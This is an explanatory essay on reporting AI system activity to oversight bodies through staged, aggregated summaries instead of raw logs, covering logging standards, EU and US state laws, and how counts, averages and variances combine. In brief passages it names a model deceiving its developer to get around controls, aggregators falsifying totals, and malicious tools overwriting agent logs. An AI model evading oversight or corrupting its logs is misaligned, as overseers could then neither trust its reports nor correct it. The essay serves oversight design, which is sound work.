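# Reporting AI system activity to oversight bodies through staged summaries instead of raw logs

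## What is a staged summary of AI activity, and why not send the logs?

A staged summary is a report on AI system activity that several parties put together in steps. The company that runs a system counts something in its own records, such as the sessions that a safety filter flagged, and sends the count to a second party, which adds up the counts from several companies. An oversight body, which may be a regulator, a public institute or an appointed outside evaluator, receives the total. The records stay with the companies that made them.

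The idea is older than its use for AI. Software companies routinely summarise telemetry, the data that a running system records about its own activity, and computer scientists have studied the same technique in networks of cheap wireless sensors. Nobody seems to use the full process for AI oversight yet. AI companies already have the records that the summaries would start from, but the later stages are a proposal that draws on methods from these other fields.

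### What one record contains

In a draft standard for logging in AI systems, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2025) define a log as an object, organised by entries, that stores information on AI system events. ISO/IEC listed the standard as under publication in mid-2026. Many things can trigger an entry: a user's request, a software error, an odd input, a suspected attack, an automated warning that the model's behaviour has drifted, or a human stepping in. The raw log is the full set of these entries, often with the text of the conversations.

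Microsoft, for example, documents each field in the audit log for its Copilot assistants. A record identifies the user, the time, the region, the agent and its version, the enabled plugins, and the model's name, version and publisher. It lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot opened, with the type of access (read, create, modify) and each item's sensitivity label. A yes-or-no field for each prompt marks jailbreak attempts, meaning attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules. The record does not include the conversation. Its message field holds only identifiers, and Microsoft confirms that for agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, the audit log keeps the ID of the transcript thread but not the transcript.

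OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for telemetry, similarly separates details about an AI system's activity from the content itself. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a record for one call to a model or one use of a tool. The fields include the model requested and the model that replied, a conversation ID, the number of tokens (word fragments) going in and out, the reason the model stopped, and the name of any tool. The text of the conversation, the system instructions, and the arguments and results of a tool call are optional and left out by default. Safety verdicts can go into a separate record. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines an "evaluation result" with the name of the test, a score, a label such as pass or fail, and an optional explanation. Both documents have the status "Development",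 so the fields may still change.

Safety researchers would like logs to hold much more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks AI agent developers to capture inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including plans the agent considered and rejected. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) adds permission checks, access to credentials, memory updates and network requests. Logs this detailed would be very useful after an incident, but they are also the ones a company will be most reluctant to hand over.

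Records from different companies can't be added up until the companies agree on what counts as one record. An agent that works on a task for an hour might call a model forty times, and a log could hold one record for the run or forty for the calls. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes these levels and does not treat run-level events as a substitute for records of individual calls. The companies also have to agree on what "flagged" means. Microsoft's field marks an attempted jailbreak in the user's prompt, whereas an OpenTelemetry evaluation judges the model's output. Even scores from two evaluations of the same kind may not be comparable, because, as OpenTelemetry notes, a score of 1 could mean "relevant" in one evaluation system and "not relevant" in another.

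### From records to a metric

An event record describes one event, while a metric usually describes many. OpenTelemetry's glossary defines a metric as a data point in a time series, which can be a raw measurement or a predefined aggregation. Suppose a company has a hundred records, each with the length of a session. It can reduce them to a histogram that counts the sessions under a minute, those between one and ten minutes, and so on, plus the number of sessions and their total length. A reader can see that twelve sessions ran for more than an hour but not which twelve, who was using the system, or what they asked for.

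### The path of one record

*Secure Distributed Data Aggregation* (Chan, Hsiao and colleagues, 2011) describes two ways of getting data from many sources to one collection point. In the simpler way, every source sends its raw data and the parties in between only forward it. In the other, each party in between combines the figures it receives from below and sends only the result upward. This second arrangement is an aggregation tree, in which the sources are the leaves, the parties that combine figures are the aggregators, and the collection point, here the oversight body, is the root. The small record sent along each branch is called a partial result.

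A deployer is an organisation that puts an AI model to use, as distinct from the developer, the company that made it. In an imaginary example, three deployers each report how many sessions they ran in one week and how many of those their safety filter flagged.

| Deployer | Flagged sessions | All sessions | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| B | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| C | 89 | 8,900 | 1% |
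| Total | 104 | 10,000 | 1.04% |

In one of B's five flagged sessions, an employee asks an AI agent for help with a contract on a Tuesday afternoon. The agent opens a file and runs a web search, and the filter marks its reply as a failure. B's server records the time, the user, the conversation ID, the model version, the two tools, the file name and the flag. If B follows the OpenTelemetry default, the record leaves out the text of the conversation, and this is the first loss of information. B might instead keep the text in a separate store with tighter access and put a pointer to it in the record, which OpenTelemetry recommends for live systems where volume or sensitive data is a concern.

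At the end of the week, B counts its flagged sessions and its total sessions. The Tuesday session adds one to each count. B sends the aggregator the pair (5, 100) with the dates of the week, and keeps the user, hour, model version, tools and file on its own server.

The aggregator might be an industry association, a contractor, or the developer whose model all three deployers use. It adds the three pairs to get (104, 10,000), which also removes B's name. This is ordinary practice in software monitoring. OpenTelemetry's *Metrics Data Model* includes among its core uses a collector that merges ten-second readings into sixty-second ones and removes the identity of the individual sources. The oversight body receives two numbers and a date range, with the Tuesday session counted among the 104.

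The parties could make these cuts differently. B could count flags separately for each model version, and the aggregator could pass on three rows instead of one. The choice matters because the total rate of 1.04% is almost the same as the rates for A and C, and it hides B's rate, which is five times theirs. B's high rate is unlikely to be bad luck. If its true rate were 1% and its sessions were independent, B would have five or more flags in a hundred sessions in roughly one week out of 300. An oversight body would probably telephone B if it saw the three rows, but would have no reason to if it saw only the total.

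### Why the logs stay where they are

The most obvious reason not to send the logs is that they can contain personal data. OpenTelemetry warns that its fields for conversation text are likely to contain sensitive information, including data about identifiable users, and it gives similar warnings for the arguments and results of tool calls. Agents' logs can also include data about people other than the user. For example, an agent that opens a contract copies the names of the people in it into the log. Leaving out the text only partly helps, since the Copilot record described above has no text and still identifies a user, a site address and a file by name.

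Raw logs can also reveal trade secrets. The published material on AI logs says little about this directly, but a full log can include the system instructions and tool definitions, which together show a competitor much of how a deployer built its product. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) raises a related concern that disclosing logs, traces and business metrics may expose companies to liability. The paper still calls for outside researchers to have structured access to the data, with legal safe harbours for the companies that provide it. That seems the right approach, because fear of liability explains why a company would hold back its logs, but it is a much weaker reason for the public to accept the secrecy, and it does not settle what the law should require.

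A third concern is the security of the forwarded logs. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a complete log is a "high-value target" because it may contain the full task, the intermediate reasoning, personal data that the agent retrieved, and the claims in its access tokens (statements about who may do what). A thief who broke into an oversight body holding everyone's logs would get 10,000 sessions, compared with 100 from breaking into B. The originals would remain at A, B and C, so the central copy would add another place to attack.

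Volume is the reason engineers usually give. OpenTelemetry's *Metrics Data Model* says that reporting every event directly would be infeasible because of the amount of data and the limited network and computing capacity to collect it. For AI oversight, this looks like the weakest of the four reasons. The claim is about monitoring software that takes readings every few seconds, and an oversight body doesn't need data that often. It could accept a weekly file, or ask for one session in a thousand. Volume is a good reason to summarise by default, but it would not justify refusing an oversight body that asked to see a particular hundred sessions.

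### What the receiver gives up

An oversight body with the raw logs could recount the flagged sessions. If the logs include text, it could also read some sessions, and might decide that the filter was too strict or had missed something serious among the other 9,896. It can do none of this if it receives only the figure "104 of 10,000."

Chan and colleagues show how easily this can be exploited with an example in which two sources each report the value 1, but the aggregator above them reports 100 instead of 2. Someone who sees only the 100 can't tell that it was changed, because the method leaves out the inputs to save communication. An aggregator could also understate the three deployers' total. Writing 14 in place of 104 would turn a flag rate of 1.04% into 0.14%, and someone who sees only the total would find the false figure as believable as the true one.

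A summary can also answer only the questions chosen before it was compiled. ISO/IEC concede in the draft standard that developers and stakeholders cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and this problem is worse for counts. If a dangerous fault in one model version comes to light in the spring, someone can still search the winter's logs for that version, provided the company kept them, but a total that combined all versions cannot be separated afterward. Even inside a company, records without text are of limited use. TechInformed reports that Microsoft's guidance on responding to AI incidents directs investigators to other tools when they need the prompts or responses.

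Some critics would say the public already has too many summaries. Strauss and colleagues complain that the chat data open to researchers is old or "overly aggregated". They also say that independent verification of companies' safety claims is nearly impossible, because only the companies can see their interaction logs and incident reports. On this view, outsiders would have to take a company's totals on trust too.

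The objection has force, but it assumes that the logs would be good evidence, and often they may not be. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* reports that in practice most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. The company also decides what its systems record. An oversight body that had every log would still have to check whether the logs were complete and unaltered. Raw logs make checking easier, but it is still necessary, so a summary that came with some other means of checking might not be much worse.

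Whether staged summaries are worth having depends on three questions. The first is which figures the parties can combine without going back to the records. They can add counts together, but they cannot calculate the median session length across A, B and C from the three separate medians. The second is what the combined figures still reveal about the people and companies behind them. B ran only 100 sessions, and five flags in so small a group could identify someone. The third is whether the oversight body can trust the figures, since an aggregator may change a total before passing it on (aggregation manipulation) and a deployer may report false data or leave records out at the start (input falsification).

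## What do oversight bodies receive today?

Under the main AI laws of the EU, California, New York and Illinois, companies must report serious incidents one at a time, and the largest developers must also send written summaries of certain risk assessments. EU regulators will also be able to ask for logs. None of these laws requires a company to send a regulator a figure like "104 of 10,000". The closest thing to a staged summary is a yearly report that each of the three American states must compile from the incidents it hears about. The first of these reports is due in January 2027.

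### The EU: logs on request

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, reserves its logging rules for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically over its whole lifetime. The records have to help people notice new risks or substantial changes to the system, and help its provider and its deployer monitor it in use. ("Provider" is the Act's word for a company that develops a system and markets it under its own name.)

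For most systems, the Act does not specify which fields the log must contain. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition on a street camera, for which the log must include the start and end time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who checked the result. Help with a contract is probably not a high-risk use, so Article 12 would not require a log of the Tuesday session at deployer B.

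Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, a minimum also given in *Obligations on providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. A company that kept to the minimum could delete October's records by the end of April, so an investigator who learned in May of an October fault would be too late to examine them.

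Under the EU AI Act, providers must report each serious incident to regulators without being asked. Article 73 usually requires the report within 15 days, but the limit is ten days after a death and two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The logs stay with the company, though Article 21 requires the provider to give a regulator access if it makes a reasoned request.

Article 72 comes closer to a staged summary. It requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use, including data from deployers, so data already has to pass up one stage, from the organisations that use a system to the company that made it. But the Act does not require providers to send the results to a regulator on a regular schedule.

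Most of this does not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation postponed many of the high-risk duties. Article 12 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Article 55 already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

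### Three American states: incidents and narratives

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that Illinois's SB 315 was signed on 6 July.

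| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for most provisions |
| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that it happened | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that it happened |
| Summaries of internal risk assessments | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
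| First aggregated report by the state | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

All three laws cover only "frontier developers", meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put the heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The three imaginary deployers would have no duties under these laws.

The bar for an incident is also high. In the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a critical safety incident is one of four things:

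- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

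Only the last can happen without injury or enormous damage. New York and Illinois use the same list. Probably none of the 104 flagged sessions in the example would qualify, even if a frontier developer had run them itself.

An incident report is a short narrative of a single incident. California's form will require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lists the same four items.

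The quarterly filings are narratives as well. They summarise any assessment the developer has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, and the laws prescribe no figures for them. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that lawmakers removed these internal assessments from SB 53's public disclosure requirements and required confidential summaries instead. Illinois does require developers to publish the risk summaries for each new model in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". The format will be of limited help unless somebody also defines the fields, because software that can open a paragraph of prose can't necessarily compare it with another company's.

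Statistics appear only in the state's own reports. California's Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. SB 53 does not expressly require the office to publish the report, but the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's online list of required reports, has a column for a link to it.

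This is a small aggregation tree, with the developers as the leaves, the office as the aggregator and the Legislature at the root. Unlike in the previous section's example, the aggregator reads a full account of every incident and knows which company sent it. The Legislature receives only the summary.

The yearly reports from the three states will be hard to combine. A developer whose model is used nationwide would have to report the same incident to all three states, and each would include it in its own report. Anyone adding the three totals would count the incident three times, and could not easily spot the duplicates because the states will have removed the names. All three laws allow developers to follow a federal reporting rule instead, once the state designates one, which might eventually produce a single list.

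Fines are the main deterrent against hiding an incident. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and California's maximum is $1 million. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028, which Wilson Sonsini describes as a first for a US state AI law. The enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all "reasonably necessary" materials, which could include logs. The audit covers the section of the law on safety frameworks and risk summaries, but the duty to report incidents is in the next section. An auditor would check whether the developer follows its own procedure for identifying incidents, but the law does not require the auditor to recount the incidents.

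### Individual decisions in a public database

For online platforms, the EU instead collects reports on individual moderation decisions. When a platform removes or restricts a user's post, the Digital Services Act requires it to give the user a statement of reasons. Article 24 also requires all but the smallest platforms to send these statements, stripped of personal data, to the European Commission, which publishes them in its Transparency Database. Each entry gives the kind of restriction, the legal or contractual ground for it, and whether software found the post or made the decision.

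The platforms have sent billions of these entries, so volume alone does not prevent a public body from collecting records. Researchers can also use old entries to answer new questions, such as how often software acted alone.

A similar rule for AI would have B send five records for its five flagged sessions, without names or text. I think most regulators would find this harder to justify if the records described private conversations rather than posts that users had meant others to see. It would also take more work, because a platform already has to write its explanation for the user, while an AI safety filter may leave only a score. The entries are still the platforms' own account of what they did, and researchers have found errors in them.

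### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 some companies promised more access than any of these laws requires. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to bring in outside evaluators, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported that month. On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press.

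The promises are not legally binding, and there seems to be no public account yet of what an embedded evaluator has seen. Evaluators who could read the raw logs could check the company's counts themselves. A regulator outside the company would still rely on a summary, but it would come from evaluators, who have less reason to make the company look good.

### Two proposals for regular data

Strauss and colleagues complained that the chat data open to researchers is too aggregated, and they propose treating AI telemetry like data on financial trades. For high-risk applications, a company would run a secure interface with three feeds. The first would carry event logs under differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result. The second would carry traces of how the system operated. The third would list facts about each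 model, such as its version, training methods and known limitations, so that researchers could connect odd behaviour in the traces to a particular model.

Access would depend on who was asking. Verified academics would get samples up to a fixed size, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators would keep the power to compel disclosure. Companies that shared data and researchers who probed it would have legal protection. The model is the suspicious activity report in American banking. A bank must file one when it detects a transaction that may be illegal, and nobody can sue it for a report made in good faith. There are penalties for failing to file and for misusing the report.

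The tiers are sensible, since an academic studying bias does not need what a regulator needs after an accident, but the event-log feed is doubtful. Differential privacy usually works by adding random noise, which barely changes a count over thousands of sessions. But a single line in a log depends almost entirely on one person, so a company would have to scramble the lines until no single one was reliable, or replace them with artificial records that have similar overall statistics. The proposal does not say which method to use, or what value to give epsilon, the parameter that sets the strength of the privacy protection. The banking comparison also fits incident reports better than a continuous feed, because a bank selects the suspicious transactions itself and reports only those.

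*Operationalizing DAESG* (2026), a non-peer-reviewed preprint on a Cambridge University Press site, combines totals with a way to check them. It covers "extraction", roughly how much attention and data AI systems and online platforms take from their users, so it would need adapting for safety. It proposes measuring extraction in tokens, prompts and time, each for a different regulatory purpose. DAESG stands for "Data and Attention ESG", after the environmental, social and governance reports that companies prepare for investors, and is meant to avoid the box-ticking that those reports have often produced.

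Under this design, platform-wide totals would go through secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that computes a total without any single server seeing the individual inputs. The totals would also have differential privacy. Separately, auditors would receive a sample of single sessions, with nothing to link one to another, so they could verify the totals without assembling any user's history.

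A sample is worthless if the company can choose it, so the preprint proposes that an outside body issue the tokens that determine which sessions are open to audit. The body would use blind signatures, which let someone sign a message without reading it, much like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper that copies the signature onto the letter inside.

The checks would follow the "three lines of defence" model from financial audit. Staff who run the system would classify the activity, a separate internal team would reconcile the figures, and an outside auditor would test them. An external body modelled on the Carbon Disclosure Project, which collects companies' environmental data, would set the standards.

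Deployer C reports that 1% of its 8,900 sessions raised a flag. An auditor who re-checked a random 300 of them would expect about 3 flagged sessions if that figure were right and about 15 if the true rate were 5%, so an understatement that large would be hard to hide. However, the sample would miss a single extremely serious session about 97% of the time. Sampling could therefore support the totals, but it could not replace the duty to report incidents.

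### Cost, confidentiality and usefulness

Industry has objected to the AI Act mostly because of the burden of complying with it. *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability* (Buckley, Byrne and colleagues) reports that Meta asked the EU to "pause the implementation", while OpenAI accepted the need to protect people but wanted much simpler rules. The paper proposes a shared catalogue of standard measures. Regulators would often compute these with automated tests whose questions the company had not seen. They would store the results in registers that several countries could share, so that companies need not repeat the work for each one. This would make the results comparable, but they would describe how a system responds to tests, not what happened when people used it.

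The feeds described by Strauss and colleagues would impose more than the "minimal overhead" they expect. Their estimate relies on the fact that monitoring tools already produce traces in similar formats. That makes exporting a file easy, but somebody would also have to vet the researchers, protect the people in the data, and get companies to agree on what a flag means. The three state laws require far less work, only a few paragraphs after a rare disaster, so the argument that reporting is too burdensome is weak against them.

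Confidentiality has had more influence on the laws. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, let developers redact what they publish, and bar the yearly report from including anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. Illinois requires developers to show auditors unredacted versions of their published documents, but lets developers make auditors read them on the premises and restrict their notes. This protects the secrets while letting someone independent see the evidence. However, the audit report that goes to the state carries the developer's redactions, which weakens the arrangement.

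Regulators may also learn little from this material. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that even full logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together. It attributes many serious failures to confusion about who was responsible for what, or to human reviewers who did not really review. A log can show that someone clicked "approve" without showing whether they had read the page. If the paper is right, even an honest count of approvals will mislead regulators.

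A more basic defect of the incident reports is that they omit the total number of sessions, so readers cannot calculate an incident rate. Suppose California reviews three incidents in one year and six in the next. The models may have become more dangerous, or people may have used them twice as much. The Legislature cannot tell which from the reports, because SB 53 does not require developers to disclose how many sessions they ran. Deployer B's pair (5, 100) contains no narrative, but it gives a rate. A regulator could easily fix this by asking for the number of sessions along with the incidents.

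## Which statistics can be combined from partial results?

An aggregator can compute an exact total, maximum or average for a whole group from one or two numbers per member, without seeing any records. Three numbers per member are enough for the variance, which measures how widely values spread around their average. Medians are harder to combine, and the next section covers them. The mathematics is well established, but in AI oversight it is harder to get companies to count the same thing without double-counting.

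### Distributive and algebraic statistics

The usual classification comes from database research. Gray, Chaudhuri and colleagues (1997), in *Data Cube*, sorted statistics by how much a program must keep about each part of the data in order to get the answer for the whole. A statistic F is distributive if there is a function G such that

F(all the data) = G( F(part 1), F(part 2), …, F(part J) ).

Some statistics can be calculated for the whole from the same statistic for each part. For a sum, minimum or maximum, the same function is applied again to the partial results. For example, the longest session across deployers A, B and C is the longest of their three longest sessions. Counts are added instead, so the deployers' 1,000, 100 and 8,900 sessions give a total of 10,000, whereas counting the three counts would give 3.

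An average is not distributive, but it is algebraic. For an algebraic statistic, G turns each part into a fixed number of values, M, and a second function H computes the answer from them:

F(all the data) = H( G(part 1), G(part 2), …, G(part J) ).

For an average, G records the sum and the count of each part, so M, the number of values per part, is two. H adds up the sums, adds up the counts, and divides the total sum by the total count. M has to stay the same however much data a part contains, so B sends two numbers for its 100 sessions and C also sends two for its 8,900.

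Gray and colleagues also class the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) and the N largest values in a set as algebraic. An oversight body could therefore ask for the ten longest session lengths across all deployers. Each deployer would send its own ten, and the aggregator would keep the ten longest of the thirty. A median is holistic, because no fixed M is enough for every set of data.

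### How TAG merges partial results

The definitions do not specify who should add and divide when there are several layers of aggregators. *TAG* (Madden, Franklin and colleagues, 2002) addresses this with a service for small battery-powered sensors that pass readings to each other by radio. Sending one bit took as much energy as 800 processor instructions, so each sensor saved energy by combining readings before passing them on.

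TAG (Tiny AGgregation) computes every statistic with three functions. The initialiser turns one reading into a partial result, and the merging function combines two partial results into one. The evaluator computes the answer from the last partial result. To average session lengths, the initialiser turns a 12-minute session into the pair (12, 1) and an 8-minute session into (8, 1). The merging function adds these to get (20, 2), and the evaluator divides 20 by 2 to get 10 minutes.

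Only the root of the tree should run the evaluator. If an aggregator below the root divides the total by the count and sends on only the average, such as "10 minutes", the count is lost and the aggregators above it can't correctly combine that average with others.

The merging function must also give the same answer whatever the order and grouping of its inputs. It therefore has to be commutative, meaning that swapping the two inputs makes no difference, and associative, meaning that the grouping makes no difference. Madden and colleagues state the condition as commutativity, which is not enough on its own. For example, averaging two flag rates is commutative but not associative. Merging A (1%) with B (5%) gives 3%, and merging that with C (1%) gives 2%. Merging A with C first gives 1%, and merging that with B gives 3%. Addition and taking the larger of two values have both properties.

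This matters in practice because nobody can fix the shape of the tree in advance. A and C might report through an industry association while B reports through the developer of its model, and B's figures might arrive two days late. A sound merging function gives the same total whatever route the figures take and whatever order they arrive in.

A merged maximum is harder to correct than a merged count. If A finds that it reported three flags too many, the aggregator can subtract three from the total. But if B withdraws the longest session of the week because its clock was wrong, the aggregator can't correct the maximum by subtraction. It needs a new maximum from B to compare with the other two, so it should keep the partial results it received as well as the merged one.

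### From count to variance

| Statistic | Partial result | Merging | Final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | n | Add | None |
| Sum | S | Add | None |
| Maximum | m | Keep the larger | None |
| Average | n, S | Add each | S / n |
| Variance | n, S, Q | Add each | Q / n − (S / n)² |

Q is the sum of the squared values, so a 12-minute session adds 144. The table below gives made-up session lengths, in minutes, for the three deployers.

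| Deployer | n | S | Q | Longest | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 15 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 100 | 2,000 | 50,000 | 55 | 20 | 100 |
| C | 8,900 | 44,500 | 302,600 | 40 | 5 | 9 |
| All | 10,000 | 50,500 | 372,600 | 55 | 5.05 | 11.76 |

The aggregator gets the first three figures in the bottom row by adding the columns, and the longest session by taking the largest of the three values. The average is 50,500 / 10,000, or 5.05 minutes. The variance is 372,600 / 10,000 minus 5.05 squared, which is 37.26 − 25.50 = 11.76. Someone with all 10,000 records would get exactly the same answers.

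The aggregator could not have calculated the overall variance from the three deployers' variances alone. Averaging them, weighted by number of sessions, gives 9.41, which is 2.35 too low because it leaves out the differences between the deployers' averages. Nearly all of that shortfall is due to B, whose sessions are four times as long as C's.

The last step in calculating the variance subtracts two numbers that can be large and nearly equal, so rounding errors may swamp the result. Programmers often avoid this by sending the count, the average and D, the sum of squared differences from the average. To merge two records, they add the two values of D and d² × n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂), where d is the gap between the two averages and n₁ and n₂ are the counts.

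### The average of the averages

The same problem affects flag rates, where it is much easier to overlook. The three deployers' rates are 1%, 5% and 1%. Their average is 2.33%, but the pooled rate is 1.04% (104 flagged sessions out of 10,000). The average is more than twice the pooled rate because it gives B's 100 sessions the same weight as C's 8,900.

The 2.33% is the average rate per deployer, which might interest a regulator that inspects deployers one by one. The pooled rate is the chance that a randomly chosen session raised a flag, which is usually what people want to know. An aggregator can compute both from the three pairs but only the 2.33% from the three percentages, so an oversight body should never accept a rate without the number of sessions it is based on.

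Pooled rates can also mislead. Suppose that in the following week A has 9 flags in 1,000 sessions, B has 80 in 2,000, and C has 63 in 7,000. Each deployer's rate has fallen, to 0.9%, 4% and 0.9%, but the pooled rate has risen to 1.52% because B, which has the highest rate, now runs a fifth of all sessions. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. A larger share of sessions did raise flags, but the totals alone don't show that B's growth was the cause.

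### One session in three logs

So far each session has appeared in only one log. In practice, B might run its agent on a rented cloud server and use a developer's model, so B, the cloud host and the developer would each have a record of its 55-minute session. If all three report it, the session adds 165 minutes to the sum instead of 55 and 3 to the count instead of 1, but the maximum is still 55.

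Madden and colleagues call this property duplicate sensitivity. They classify counts, sums and averages as duplicate-sensitive, but not maximums, minimums or counts of distinct values.

Double counting changes a flag rate when it inflates sessions and flags by different proportions. If all three layers reported every session and every flag, the total would be 312 out of 30,000, which is still 1.04%. But a cloud host probably doesn't run the deployers' safety filters. If one host served all three deployers and reported their 10,000 sessions with no flags, the total would be 104 out of 20,000, and the double counting would halve the rate to 0.52%.

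TAG deals with duplicates by requiring the network to deliver at most one copy of each message. That would not help here, because B, the host and the developer each send a separate message about the same session.

The simplest remedy is to make one party responsible for reporting each session. The deployer is the natural choice because it runs the filter and knows when a session begins and ends. (When people use a developer's own chat app, the developer is the deployer.) The host and the developer could still send their counts as a cross-check, provided the aggregator keeps them in separate columns and never adds them to the deployer's counts.

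The other remedy is a shared identifier, which lets an aggregator recognise three records as one session. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists two candidates. The first is a unique ID for each model response, which the deployer and the developer would normally both have, but a session can contain dozens of responses. The second is a conversation ID, which fits a session better, but the developer or the host may never receive it.

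Shared identifiers also have drawbacks. To count distinct sessions exactly, the parties have to send lists of IDs, and Madden and colleagues note that such a partial result grows with the number of distinct values. The three deployers would send 10,000 IDs instead of three numbers, and the aggregator could use the IDs to link one company's records to another's. The aggregator also has to remove duplicates before adding anything, because it can't identify them from totals. In most cases a designated reporter looks like the better choice, with identifiers used for occasional audits.

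Counting a report twice doesn't change a maximum, but losing one can. Madden and colleagues warn that statistics that pick out single values behave unpredictably when messages are lost, whereas a random subset still gives a good estimate of an average. If B's report were lost, the longest reported session would fall from 55 minutes to 40, but the average would fall only from 5.05 to 4.90. For the same reason, a company that logs one session in a thousand can report a useful average but not a useful maximum.

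### What the companies must agree on first

Companies need to settle at least five things before anyone adds their figures together, and OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI help with some of them.

Companies first need to agree on which event to count. OpenTelemetry distinguishes nine kinds of operation, including a chat request, a tool call and an agent run, so companies could at least agree to count only one kind. They could also define a session as one conversation ID. Agreeing on a flag is harder because OpenTelemetry does not specify which values an evaluation label should use or how bad a reply must be to fail. It recommends only that the label have few possible values and that whoever implements it document them.

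Partial results also need to cover the same time window. In TAG, all the readings behind one result belong to the same interval. Deployers would need a common time zone and a rule for sessions that run past midnight on Sunday, such as assigning each session to the week in which it started. Without such a rule, a conversation that a user reopens the following week would count in both weeks. Weeks also don't fit evenly into months, as Gray and colleagues point out, so one company's weekly reports can't be reconciled with another's monthly reports. Daily counts can be added up to give either weekly or monthly totals.

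OpenTelemetry's conventions are most useful for recording the model version. A request for "gpt-4" might get a reply from "gpt-4-0613", and a record can name both. Oversight bodies should ask for counts grouped by the model that replied. The provider field is less reliable. OpenTelemetry warns that the logging software fills it in from the information available to it and may be wrong, because several companies' models can be reached through the same kind of interface.

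The denominator needs as much care as the number of flags. If B's filter examined only 50 of its 100 sessions, it flagged 10% of the sessions it examined, not 5%. A regulator might prefer flags per million tokens, since more can go wrong in a long session. Companies would then have to agree on which tokens to count. OpenTelemetry now recommends including cached tokens (text that the provider has stored from an earlier request) in the input total.

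Finally, the report must distinguish a count of zero from a missing report. A post on OpenTelemetry's *Blog* (2026) points out that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. If B sends (0, 100), it had a good week. If B sends nothing and the aggregator treats that as zero, the total becomes 99 out of 9,900, exactly 1%, which looks slightly better than before. An easy fix is to add a third number to each partial result, always 1, to count the report itself. The aggregator sums these like any other count, and the oversight body can see that only two of the three expected reports arrived.

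OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* defines metrics for tokens and time, such as how long a request took, which engineers need to control costs and delays. It defines no standard metric for flagged sessions, the figure an oversight body would want most, so each company would have to build one from its own evaluation records.

The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the generative AI fields in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37, for example, renamed the provider field, so a program that looked for the old name would find nothing in the records of a company that had updated. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that version 1.42.0 moved all of these conventions to their own repository in June. That repository still had no official release on 21 August, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI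 Conventions* (2026).

A regulator could still build on these conventions, but it would have to name the exact version of the fields it wanted and write its own definitions of a flag, the reporting week and the denominator, which might take a few pages. That seems better than waiting for a stable version, which might not cover safety flags anyway.

### When the filter makes mistakes

Even when everyone agrees on definitions, the number of flagged sessions can differ from the number of real cases, because filters miss some real cases and raise false alarms. When real cases are rare, most flags can be false.

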